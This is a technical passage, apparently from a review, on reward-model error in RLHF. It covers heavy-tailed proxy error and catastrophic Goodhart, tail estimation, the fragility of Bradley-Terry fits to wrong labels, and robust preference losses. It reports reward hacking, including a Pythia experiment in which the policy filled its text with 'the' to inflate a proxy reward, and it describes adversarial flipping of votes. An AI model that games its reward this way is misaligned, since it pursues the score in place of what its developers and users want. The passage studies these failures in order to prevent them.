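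*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) provides evidence of this kind of dependence. The study used Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had a larger variance. Suppose, for example, that correct and wrong answers are equally common, that correct ones score 1 on average with standard deviation 1, and that wrong ones score 0 on average with standard deviation 1.5. If both distributions are normal, correct answers outnumber wrong ones by 1.7 to 1 above a score of 2, but wrong answers outnumber correct ones by about 14 to 1 above a score of 5, even though neither distribution is heavy-tailed.

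Dependence between the error and the true reward may also explain why policies trained on light-tailed rewards still deteriorate. Kwa and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which prolonged optimisation against small reward models lowered the gold score, and suggest that responses with a large error may also have features that people dislike.

### Whether training finds these policies

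The theorems show that bad policies exist near the reference policy, but training may not reach them. A training run learns only from the responses it samples, and a million samples from the reference policy have a one-in-a-million chance of including a response from the one-in-a-trillion group. Training could still reach these policies in stages, because each update makes high-scoring responses more common. Kwa and colleagues think the KL divergence is more likely to grow with the reward than to vanish, in which case the true reward might also rise.

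They are more pessimistic about the common practice of adjusting β to hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. A policy can exploit larger errors without increasing the divergence only if it exploits them less often or lets the quality of its other responses fall. Once the proxy reward is very high, the policy loses less by lowering quality.

To test whether this failure can occur in training, Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward, and made the proxy reward by adding an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They held the KL divergence near a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, the word filled its responses and the proxy reward exceeded a billion.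 The experiment shows that a policy can find such an error, although this error was designed to be easy to find.

Zhang and colleagues changed the tail of a proxy reward, but not its ranking of responses, by raising the absolute value of each score to a power of up to 10 and restoring its sign. With the new scores, the proxy reward generally kept rising as a KL-penalised policy moved away from the reference policy, while the gold score rose and then collapsed. Two rewards that rank responses identically can therefore lead to very different policies.

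No real reward model is heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because a model that reads texts of limited length has finitely many possible inputs and therefore a highest score. Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well up to its maximum. If developers clip the reward to between −10 and 10, a KL divergence of 0.0017 nats can move the mean by at most about 0.6. But clipping discards information if the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system that would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

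### The Hill estimator

To find out whether real reward models have heavy tails, researchers need to estimate a tail from a sample. The Hill estimator uses only the largest observations. For a chosen number k, it averages the logarithms of the ratios between each of the k largest values and the next largest value:

Hill estimate = (1/k) · [ln(x₁/xₖ₊₁) + … + ln(xₖ/xₖ₊₁)],

where x₁ is the largest value, x₂ the second largest, and so on. If the tail is a power law, 1/xᵃ, these logarithms average 1/a, so a tail of 1/x² gives an estimate near 0.5. If the five largest scores are 40, 20, 16, 12 and 10 and k is 4, the estimate is 0.68, which corresponds to a tail of about 1/x^1.5.

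The estimate is noisy when k is small, but a large k includes values from outside the tail. Researchers therefore plot the estimate against k and look for a range where it is stable. Light-tailed data also give positive estimates, which fall towards zero further into the tail. The table shows the estimator's average values in very large samples.

| Distribution | Using the top 1% | Using the top 0.1% |
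|---|---|---|
| Power law, tail 1/x⁵ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Exponential | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Normal | 0.13 | 0.08 |

With 30,000 observations, the top 0.1 per cent contains only 30 values, and the standard error for the power law is about 0.04. The estimates for the power law and the exponential would then differ by only about two standard errors.

The estimator has a weakness when rewards are fitted to comparisons, because its estimate depends on the level of the reward, which comparisons leave arbitrary. Adding 10 to each of the five scores above leaves every reward gap unchanged but lowers the estimate from 0.68 to 0.42.

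### Measurements from 2024

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat.

The Pythia scores on random tokens were close to normal. The Starling scores on the chatbot's texts were too, apart from a longer tail of low scores, and the Hill estimate didn't settle at any value. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Their upper tail was heavier than a normal distribution's and included an outlier, and the Hill estimate was near 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues consider this consistent with a light tail. A stable value of 0.20 would indicate a power law, but as the table shows, an exponential distribution can give almost the same estimate.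 The chatbot's texts are also better evidence than random tokens, because the theorems concern the tail of the reward under the reference policy.

An adversarial search for high Starling scores also failed to find an input that would raise the average reward much without a large divergence from the chatbot. The best input it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's texts, but the chatbot was extremely unlikely to produce it. A policy that used this input 1 per cent of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chatbot.

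These results don't rule out heavy-tailed error. If none of 16,000 texts scores above some level, the probability of exceeding that level could still be as high as about 0.02 per cent. The example of catastrophic Goodhart used responses with a probability of 10⁻¹², which is far too rare to appear in such a sample. The results also measure the proxy reward, not its error. A heavy-tailed error could in principle cancel against a heavy-tailed true reward and leave a light-tailed sum, although Kwa and colleagues don't expect this in practice.

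### Later measurements

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that the upper tails of reward scores are close to normal when a language model samples its responses in the ordinary way. Many of these studies measured the scores to decide how many responses to sample, and didn't test for heavy tails.

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, used a Skywork-Reward-V2 model to score 5,000 completions of each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem. The bulk of the score distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. *BEACON* (2025) reports roughly normal scores for a typical prompt under a Nemotron reward model, with some unusually low scores. *AdaBoN* (2025) found smooth distributions, with a pronounced skew towards low scores when the reward model ArmoRM scored responses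 from a Qwen language model. A long lower tail matters less here, because a policy in training exploits scores that are too high.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined the gold scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts and found that they are not always normally distributed. This doesn't show that the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, because a non-normal distribution can have light tails, and gold scores stand in for the true reward rather than measuring the proxy's error.

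Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, applied a version of the Hill estimator to the scores of 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts, and reported tails ranging from light to heavy. But they had scaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and their estimator measures how closely the top scores cluster near 1. A "heavy" tail in their sense means that many responses score near the maximum, so their results aren't evidence of the extreme scores that catastrophic Goodhart requires.

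Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows how easily such estimates mislead. Zhou fitted a curve to the scores from a toxicity classifier that were above a high threshold, and estimated a shape parameter, which is positive for a power law and zero for an exponential tail. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model's inputs appeared to raise the parameter by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The fit was also distorted because the classifier's scores are probabilities, which can't exceed 1. On this scale, the estimates for the four language models were 0.9 to 1.2, which would indicate very heavy tails. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no upper limit, and used a higher threshold, the estimates were between −0.18 and 0.

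Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 between two shape parameters takes at least 1,570 scores above the threshold in each sample, or about 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the top 5 per cent. As Zhou notes, Kwa and colleagues avoided the problem with bounded scores in their 2024 reward-model measurements by using raw scores. But they didn't fit this kind of curve or check whether its shape was stable across thresholds.

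The clearest sign of a heavier tail in a recent reward model comes from an adversarial search by Zhang and colleagues. They agree that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a policy to seek high scores from a 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 model under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than a normal distribution's. The Skywork score kept rising, while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell. They judged the tail partly by the MGF of the sampled scores, which grew faster than a normal distribution's. An MGF computed from a finite sample is always finite, so this result shows a tail heavier than normal but can't establish that it is heavier than exponential. The scores also came from policies trained to raise them, whereas the theorems require a heavy tail under the reference policy.

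## Why is the maximum-likelihood estimate fragile?

Training a policy against a proxy reward favours responses that the reward overrates, so it matters how errors in the data become errors in the reward. Maximising the Bradley-Terry likelihood is a form of logistic regression and has the same weaknesses. A wrong label influences the estimate most on pairs where it is least plausible, and its influence grows with the difference between the features of the two responses.

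### The gradient for one comparison

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w. Let x be the features of response A minus those of response B, so the reward gap is Δ = w·x. The label y is 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if the annotator chose B. The loss on this comparison is its negative log-likelihood:

−y·log σ(Δ) − (1 − y)·log(1 − σ(Δ)).

The slope of log σ(Δ) is 1 − σ(Δ), and the slope of log(1 − σ(Δ)) is −σ(Δ), so the slope of the loss in Δ is σ(Δ) − y. By the chain rule, the gradient in the weights is

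(σ(Δ) − y) · x.

The first factor is the predicted probability minus the label. If the model scores A 5 points above B, this factor has size 0.007 for a vote for A and 0.993 for a vote for B. In general, when the scores differ by Δ, the factor is exp(Δ) times as large for a vote for the lower-scored response as for a vote for the higher-scored one. This ratio is 148 at a gap of 5 and about 22,000 at a gap of 10.

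These weights are correct if the Bradley-Terry model is correct. At a true gap of 5, votes for A outnumber votes for B by 148 to 1, so the two pulls cancel. If annotators also press the wrong button 1 per cent of the time, B's share of the votes rises from 0.67 to 1.66 per cent, and the pulls cancel at an estimated gap of 4.1 instead. DPO weights its gradient in the same way. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this weighting aggressive because the weight is largest when the model most strongly contradicts the label.

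The second factor, x, has no upper limit unless the features are bounded. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that in reward models built on language models, the gradient grew with the distance between the two responses' final-layer features, even among pairs with nearly the same prediction error. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs for testing reward models, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest average gradients. For example, two programs that differ by a single bug have almost the same features, so the model learns little from the pair even when it ranks them wrongly. Normalisation layers cap the distance but don't make it equal across pairs.

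### The influence function

The influence function measures how fast the fitted weights change as copies of one comparison enter the data. At the fitted weights, the average gradient is zero. If a fraction ε of the data now consists of the added comparison, the new fit satisfies

(1 − ε) · (average gradient of the original data) + ε · (gradient of the added comparison) = 0.

Differentiating at ε = 0 gives the influence function:

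H⁻¹ · (y − σ(Δ)) · x,

where H is the average of σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))·x·xᵀ over the original data. H measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

If a reward has one feature with a true weight of 1, and the feature differences in the data follow a standard normal distribution, then H is about 0.144.

| Feature difference of the added pair | Influence with the correct label | Influence with the wrong label |
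|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | −5.1 |
| 10 | 0.003 | −69 |
| 100 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ | −693 |

A mislabelled pair's influence on the estimate grows in proportion to its feature difference, whereas a correctly labelled pair with a large feature difference has almost no influence because the model already predicts its label. If one comparison in a thousand has a feature difference of 100 and the wrong label, the fitted weight falls from 1 to about 0.45. If one in two hundred does, the weight becomes negative and the model ranks every pair backwards.

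*A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) shows the same pattern with two features, and calls the harmless extremes good leverage points and the harmful ones bad leverage points. It notes that the influence is bounded with respect to the label, because a label can take only two values. But a bounded influence can still be large, and *A new robust approach for the polytomous logistic regression model* (2024) warns that this bound does not imply robustness to wrong labels, which maximum likelihood is known to lack.

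If the gap between A and B depends only on people's answers to that pair, and a share p of them prefer A, then H is p(1 − p) and a vote for B has influence −1/(1 − p). The influence is −3.3 when p is 70 per cent and −1,000 when p is 99.9 per cent. The pull of the vote never exceeds 1, but the loss is so flat when the gap is large that a small pull moves the estimate a long way.

A robust estimator is called redescending if it ignores a label once the label becomes implausible enough. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO lacks this property. When a flipped label contradicts a reward gap, the label's influence tends to a constant above zero as the gap grows.

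A heavy-tailed link limits the influence of extreme features, but it doesn't make the estimator redescending, which would require that influence to fall back to zero. With the Cauchy link and one feature, the reward gap is Δ = wx, where x is the feature difference and w is its weight. For a wrong label, the slope of the loss is about 1/Δ when Δ is large. Multiplying by x gives a pull on w of about 1/w, so a feature difference of 1,000 has about the same pull as one of 100. *Robustness against outliers in ordinal response model via divergence approach* (2022) obtains a similar result under Student's t noise for ordered answers, such as ratings, where the influence of an extreme observation stays bounded but never returns to zero.

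### What random flips do

If a share p of people truly prefer A and a share η of labels flips at random, the earlier formula for random flips gives A's share of the recorded votes as

p + (1 − 2p)η.

As the number of answers grows, the fitted probability converges to this value instead of p, as Liang and colleagues prove for DPO. The table shows the effect of flipping 5 per cent of labels.

| True preference for A | Fitted preference | True gap | Fitted gap |
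|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 86% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 94.1% | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 99.9% | 94.9% | 6.9 | 2.9 |

The 70 per cent preference barely changes, while the largest gap shrinks by more than half. No fitted gap can exceed ln 19, or about 2.94, so a 99 per cent preference and a 99.9 per cent preference get nearly the same fitted gap.

Flipped labels can make the fit misrank pairs that nobody compared, even when fewer than half the labels flip and the majority is still right on every compared pair. Suppose that responses A, B, C and D have true rewards of 6, 4, 2 and 0, and that annotators compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. If 5 per cent of the labels flip, the fitted gaps are 2.90, 1.68 and 1.68. The fit ranks B above A, because it places B 3.36 above D and A only 2.90 above D, although A's true reward is 2 points higher than B's. This happens because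 the flips shrink the one large gap more than the two smaller gaps combined.

Flips that all favour the same response are more dangerous than random flips. Reversing a 70 per cent majority takes random flips on more than half of the votes, but someone who alters only votes for the majority response needs to change just over 20 per cent of all votes. A consistent bias among annotators can have the same effect without malice. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) points out that a steady preference for concise responses or familiar formats can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. The fitted reward then includes the bias, and a test of fit does not detect it.

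When the leading options are close, very few answers may decide which one ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two language models. They used a first-order approximation, closely related to the influence function, to find the votes that most supported the top model's lead, then removed those votes and refitted the scores. Removing 0.003 per cent of the votes, three in every 100,000, was enough to change the top-ranked model. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully written prompts, were notably more robust. These are worst-case removals, so they don't show that the same number of random errors would change the ranking.

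### Fitting the wrong link

Random flips are one example of a misspecified link, meaning that the true link differs from the one in the model. More data cannot remove the resulting error. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show what the fit converges to. The expected Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

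the average, over compared pairs, of KL(true preference ‖ fitted preference),

where each pair counts in proportion to how often annotators compare it. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood therefore finds the reward closest to the true preferences in KL divergence, as in the earlier DPO example. If some reward fits the true preferences exactly, the fit recovers them on the compared pairs. Otherwise, the answer depends partly on which pairs the developer chose to show people.

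Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. They altered a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that no reward could reproduce them, but kept the closest reward the same. After about 131,000 comparisons, both fits were close to that reward. The average error in the predicted preferences was 2.8 percentage points for the original data and 6.6 for the altered data.

The fit can rank responses correctly even if the true link isn't the Bradley-Terry one. When the gradient is zero, the model predicts each response's actual number of wins. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the fit therefore ranks responses by their total wins. This ranking is correct as long as the same increasing link applies to every pair, because a better response then wins more often than a worse one against any given opponent. The example with four responses doesn't meet the condition of equally frequent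 comparisons, because annotators compare only three of the six pairs.

Xing gives an example that breaks the second. Three responses, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but some differences are easier to notice than others. People prefer A to B and A to C 60 per cent of the time, and B to C 88 per cent of the time. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, and annotators compare every pair equally often. But A wins 1.20 of its two comparisons on average and B wins 1.28, so the fitted rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. Policies trained on this reward would favour B, the second-best response.

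The estimate is fragile here because attention varies between pairs, so no single link function describes all the answers. Xing also proves that no estimator can use the answers alone to distinguish a small difference in quality from a large one that people tend to miss.

Tests on real data often reject the Bradley-Terry model, though the misfit can be small. Xing examined 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models. After Xing fitted a score for each model, 4.2 per cent of the variation in log-odds remained unexplained as cycles, compared with the 2.5 per cent expected from sampling noise alone. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, but the misfit amounted to only 0.0034 bits per comparison. The votes combine many prompts and voters, so the cycles may not come from limited attention.

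Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, rejected the Bradley-Terry model on all eight datasets they tested, which included chess, tennis and Chatbot Arena. Elo is a chess rating system that updates Bradley-Terry scores after each game. Elo or one of two close relatives still predicted results better than more flexible systems on every dataset except the card game Hearthstone. Flexible systems have more quantities to estimate, which is a disadvantage when each player has few games. Tang and colleagues warn that good predictions don't guarantee a correct ranking when some pairings are much more common than others.

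Developers could instead estimate the link along with the rewards. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) does this with isotonic regression, which fits an increasing curve without assuming its shape. Developers then don't have to choose a link in advance, but the method still assumes that one link applies to every pair.

### Near-certain preferences

If all ten people asked prefer A to B, the log-likelihood is 10·log σ(Δ), where Δ is the reward of A minus the reward of B. This keeps rising as Δ grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of Δ is infinite. One more vote, for B, brings the estimate down to ln 10, or about 2.3.

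*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) gives the general condition for finite estimates, which goes back to Zermelo and Ford. For every way of dividing the responses into two groups, some response in the first group must have beaten one in the second. A response that has never lost breaks this condition. In preference datasets where each response appears in only one pair, no chosen response has ever lost, so a model with a separate reward for each response would have no finite estimate.

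Sharing parameters helps only if the model can't fit every label. Data are perfectly separable when some set of weights gives every chosen response a higher reward than the rejected one. Doubling those weights doubles every gap and raises the likelihood, so the weights grow without limit. A large reward network can often fit all its training labels, and the size of its rewards then depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large weights, as well as on what people preferred.

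Even when the estimate is finite, large gaps take far more data to estimate precisely. The information each answer provides about the gap Δ is p(1 − p), which falls roughly as exp(−Δ). For a 70 per cent preference, 100 answers give a standard error of 0.22. Reaching the same standard error takes about 3,200 answers at a gap of 5 and about 460,000 at a gap of 10.

Errors at large gaps also spread to other pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives an example in which A beats B with probability 0.99 and B beats C with probability 0.02. The odds are 99 and 1/49, so A should beat C with probability of about 0.67.

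Suppose that two training runs both learn the second probability correctly but miss the first by about one percentage point in opposite directions. One run learns 0.9999 and predicts that A beats C with probability 0.995 (Xu and Kankanhalli print 0.96, but their formula gives 0.995). The other learns 0.9801 and predicts 0.50. Both runs would look accurate on the pairs in the data, yet their predictions for A against C differ by almost 0.5.

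Changing the link function doesn't prevent this. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that, for any smooth, symmetric and increasing link, a predicted preference can become arbitrarily sensitive to another preference as the other nears certainty. With the Cauchy link, the two runs would predict 0.9999 and 0.53.

### The case for maximum likelihood

If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, maximum likelihood is efficient: no other well-behaved estimator is more precise in large samples. This is partly because it gives heavy weight to surprising answers, and how rarely preferences are reversed indicates the size of the reward gap. Reducing the weight of these answers because they are probably mistakes therefore also discards real evidence.

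For a reward linear in its features, the loss is also convex, because its curvature, σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))·x·xᵀ, is never negative in any direction. Training therefore cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one. Redescending losses lack this guarantee, but a reward network trained end to end lacks it even with the maximum-likelihood loss.

Wrong labels alone have bounded influence when the features are bounded and the data vary enough in every direction to keep H away from zero. Random flips also shrink the reward gap on each compared pair, so the policy tends to favour the preferred response less strongly. With β = 1 and a true 99.9 per cent preference for A over B, flipping 5 per cent of the labels reduces the factor by which the best policy multiplies the odds of A against B from 999 to about 19. The extreme rewards behind catastrophic Goodhart are more likely to come from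 separable data or extreme features than from random label flips.

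## Which loss functions limit the pull of wrong labels?

Maximum likelihood gives the most influence to the labels that most contradict the fitted reward. Robust losses change this weighting, but most require knowing how many labels are wrong or assuming something about which ones are.

Let g be the fitted reward of the response the annotator marked as better, minus the fitted reward of the other response. The slope of the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(g), has size 1 − σ(g), which we call the label's weight. When the fitted rewards differ by 10, the weight is almost exactly 1 for a label that contradicts them (g = −10) and about 0.00005 for one that agrees with them (g = 10).

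A convex loss can cap the weight of a wrong label but cannot bring that weight back to zero. The slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right, so a loss that slopes downwards at g = 0 is at least as steep at g = −10. Redescending losses, which do bring the weight back to zero, are therefore non-convex and can have poor local minima.

### Losses that use a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label flips at random with a known probability ε below one half. Their loss, robust DPO (rDPO), is

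[−(1 − ε)·log σ(g) + ε·log σ(−g)] / (1 − 2ε).

On average over the flips, this loss equals the ordinary loss on the true label. Let L be the ordinary loss on the true label and M the loss on the reversed label. The numerator is (1 − ε)L − εM when the recorded label is right, which has probability 1 − ε, and (1 − ε)M − εL when it is wrong, which has probability ε. The average of the numerator is (1 − 2ε)L, and dividing by 1 − 2ε gives L.

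Because log σ(−g) = log σ(g) − g, the loss simplifies to −log σ(g) − g·ε/(1 − 2ε). It is still convex for a linear reward, but it adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight of every label, right or wrong. At ε = 0.4 it adds 2, so a wrong label that contradicts a gap of 10 has a weight of 3, three times its weight under DPO. A correct label on the same pair has a weight of 2. Six labels in ten are correct, so the two pulls balance on average (0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3), but the correction does not protect against an individual wrong label.

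When a single pair has many labels, rDPO turns the recorded share q favouring one response into a fitted preference of (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the assumed flip rate. If 5 per cent of labels are flipped, a true preference of 99 per cent is recorded as 94.1 per cent. Setting ε to 5 per cent recovers the true reward gap of 4.6, while setting it to 2 per cent gives a gap of 3.2. Setting it to 10 per cent gives a fitted preference of 105 per cent, which no finite gap can fit. Overestimating the flip rate can therefore produce the extreme rewards that make a proxy dangerous to optimise.

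Chowdhury and colleagues guarantee an estimation error of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. Matching the precision of clean data takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, which is 1.6 times as many when 10 per cent of labels are flipped, 4 times at 25 per cent and 25 times at 40 per cent. This rate holds for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to normalisation. For neural policies, the bound includes a term that more data do not remove. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest reward gap the policy can express. Chowdhury and colleagues tune ε by cross-validation, though Fujisawa and colleagues object that such methods need a clean validation set.

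Label smoothing, which Mitchell applied to DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO (cDPO), has the loss

−(1 − ε)·log σ(g) − ε·log σ(−g) = −log σ(g) + εg.

The linear term has the opposite sign to the one in rDPO, so smoothing further shrinks reward gaps that flipped labels have already shrunk. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, a true preference of 99 per cent appears as 89.2 per cent, and smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the fitted preference to 81.4 per cent. Together, the flips and smoothing reduce the gap from 4.6 to 1.5. Smoothing does keep rewards finite when every recorded label agrees, because the fitted gap is then ln((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.2 for ε = 0.1. It therefore helps much more with near-certain preferences than with wrong labels, whose weight it reduces only from 1 to 0.9.

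A third way to use ε is to include the flips in the likelihood, which gives the loss −log[ε + (1 − 2ε)·σ(g)]. Chowdhury and colleagues start from this loss and reject it, along with label smoothing, because its average differs from the clean loss. However, if the flip model is right and data are unlimited, this loss is lowest at the true preferences, whereas the label-smoothing loss is not. It is also redescending, so with ε = 0.1, a label that contradicts a gap of 10 has a weight of only 0.0004, because under this model it is almost certainly a flip. Its drawbacks are that it is non-convex and still requires knowing ε.

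Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO by training GPT-2 large, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied both the true preferences and the gold score. After they flipped 40 per cent of the labels on 10,000 training pairs, rDPO reached an average gold score of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. DPO on the flipped labels reached 0.88 and label smoothing 0.83. When they instead fitted a separate reward model and then trained the policy by reinforcement learning, the corrected loss reached 0.94, smoothing 0.87 and the ordinary loss 0.78. The artificial flips matched the assumption behind the loss exactly, and the experiment excluded pairs whose classifier scores differed by 0.1 or less.

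### Distributionally robust losses

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst distribution within some distance of the data. Its standard form is unsuitable for limiting the pull of wrong labels, because it gives more weight to pairs with a high loss. With a KL penalty of strength 1 on the distance, each pair's weight is proportional to exp(loss). A label that contradicts a reward gap of 10 has a loss of about 10, so it gets about 22,000 times the weight of a label with almost no loss.

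Dr. DPO, the method of Wu and colleagues, goes in the other direction despite its name. Fujisawa and colleagues give its loss as

−β′ · log(average of σ(g)^(1/β′)),

where β′ is a positive constant. This is the lowest value that the average loss plus β′ times a KL penalty can take as the distribution varies, so Dr. DPO trains on a favourable reweighting of the data. Differentiating the formula shows that each label's ordinary weight is multiplied by σ(g)^(1/β′) and divided by the average of that quantity over the data.

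In Dr. DPO, the factor σ(g)^(1/β′) tends to zero as a label becomes less plausible, so the label's weight does too. Fujisawa and colleagues state that Dr. DPO is not redescending, but this does not follow from the formula. In training, however, developers compute the average over a small batch. If the batch contained a single pair, the factor would cancel and Dr. DPO would reduce to DPO.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the worst-case approach only to the labels. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimated probability q that people prefer A to B. It then replaces q with the value p that gives the highest loss, subject to

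(p − q)² ≤ ρ·q(1 − q),

where ρ sets how far p may move. If the model already favours A, the worst case is q − √(ρ·q(1 − q)), or zero if that is negative. With ρ = 0.1, a 70 per cent preference becomes 55.5 per cent, and the fitted gap falls from 0.85 to 0.22. A 60 per cent preference would become 44.5 per cent, which would reverse the order, so the loss is lowest when A and B have equal rewards. DPO-PRO thus discourages confident rewards where people are divided, at almost no computational cost.

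However, it has no effect on the usual dataset with one answer per pair, because q is then 0 or 1, the permitted distance is zero, and the loss is that of DPO, as Kim and colleagues point out. They suggest estimating q from several votes, a language model judge, or an existing reward model, or replacing the labels 1 and 0 with 1 − ε and ε. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, a wrong label that contradicts a large gap has a weight of 0.995, compared with 0.9 under label smoothing alone, because the worst case adds weight to labels that contradict the model.

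### Caps, bounded terms and counts

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats wrong labels as rare outliers. The method adds a separate term δ to g for each comparison and a penalty of λ|δ| to the loss, which keeps most of the δ terms at zero. If λ is 0.2, for example, δ stays at zero when a label's ordinary weight is below 0.2, and otherwise rises until the weight has fallen to 0.2. The method therefore caps every weight at λ, and a non-zero δ marks a suspicious label. The loss stays convex for a linear reward.

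The cap also applies to correct but surprising labels, which carry information about the size of the reward gap. On a pair where 70 per cent of people truly prefer A, a cap of 0.2 raises the fitted preference for A to 91 per cent and the reward gap from 0.85 to 2.4. Bukharin and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the number of comparisons, so it does not cover a dataset in which a fixed 10 per cent of labels are wrong.

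ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, combines the DPO loss with the term σ(−g), which is bounded between 0 and 1. This term gives a label the weight σ(g)·σ(−g), which approaches 0 when g is very large or very negative. If a share q of the recorded labels favours A and the fitted probability of A is s, the average of the term is q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s. This is linear in s, so its minimum is at s = 1 if q is above one half and at s = 0 if q is below. Random flips of fewer than half the labels do not change which response has the majority, so the minimum stays at the same value of s.

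By the same argument, the bounded term alone recovers the direction of a preference but not its strength. The fitted preference is 100 per cent whether 51 or 99 per cent of people prefer a response. Partly for this reason, Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss, and in their main experiments they give the bounded term 14 times the weight of the DPO term. With that mixture, the weight of a label that contradicts a very large gap falls only to a quarter of the maximum.

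ROPO also alternates training with filtering. After each round, it drops the pairs with the highest loss, normally the top 20 per cent. For the prompt in each dropped pair, it samples new responses, pairs them with the original responses, which it treats as worse, and adds the new pair with the lowest loss. In a test on summaries of forum posts, 60 per cent of the fifth of pairs with the highest ROPO loss had flipped labels, compared with 34 per cent when pairs were ranked by DPO's loss.

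Liang and colleagues ran an ablation on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, that separates the effects of some of these components. They trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

| Training method | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.2% | 86.3% |
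| With filtering | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| With filtering and new responses | 91.1% | 87.7% |

The loss alone reduced performance by 1.4 points without added label flips and improved it by 3.6 points with 40 per cent flips. On the forum summaries, full ROPO beat DPO by 16 points even without added flips. Liang and colleagues attribute this lead to wrong labels already in the data, but the new responses may also have contributed.

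A heavy-tailed link, such as the Cauchy, also limits the pull of wrong labels, but it makes the loss non-convex. It also spreads the fitted rewards much further apart, as the earlier example with 999 votes in 1,000 shows.

Developers who only need a ranking can count wins instead of fitting a link function. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) analyses this method. A wrong label changes the win counts of the two responses by one each, however large the reward gap between them. If each response is compared with the others equally often, flipping labels at random with probability ε < 1/2 turns an average win rate of w into ε + (1 − 2ε)w, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But counting needs many comparisons per response and gives no score to responses that nobody has compared.

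### Density-power losses and Hölder-DPO

The density-power divergence, which Basu and colleagues introduced in 1998, multiplies each observation's pull by its fitted probability raised to a power γ. Setting γ = 0 gives maximum likelihood. For a comparison with two possible labels, setting γ = 1 is equivalent to minimising the squared difference between the label, coded as 0 or 1, and the fitted probability that it is 1. The closely related γ-divergence also discounts improbable observations.

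Fujisawa and colleagues build Hölder-DPO on a family that contains both. For a data distribution p and a model q, the objective is

S(p, q) = φ(E_p[q^γ] / ∫q^(1+γ)) · ∫q^(1+γ),

where E_p is the average over the data and φ is a continuous function with φ(1) = −1 and φ(h) ≥ −h^(1+γ). The choice φ(h) = γ − (1 + γ)h gives the density-power divergence, which Hölder-DPO uses. The choice φ(h) = −h^(1+γ) gives a form of the γ-divergence. This form does not change when one multiplies the model by a constant, so it cannot reveal what share of the data is clean.

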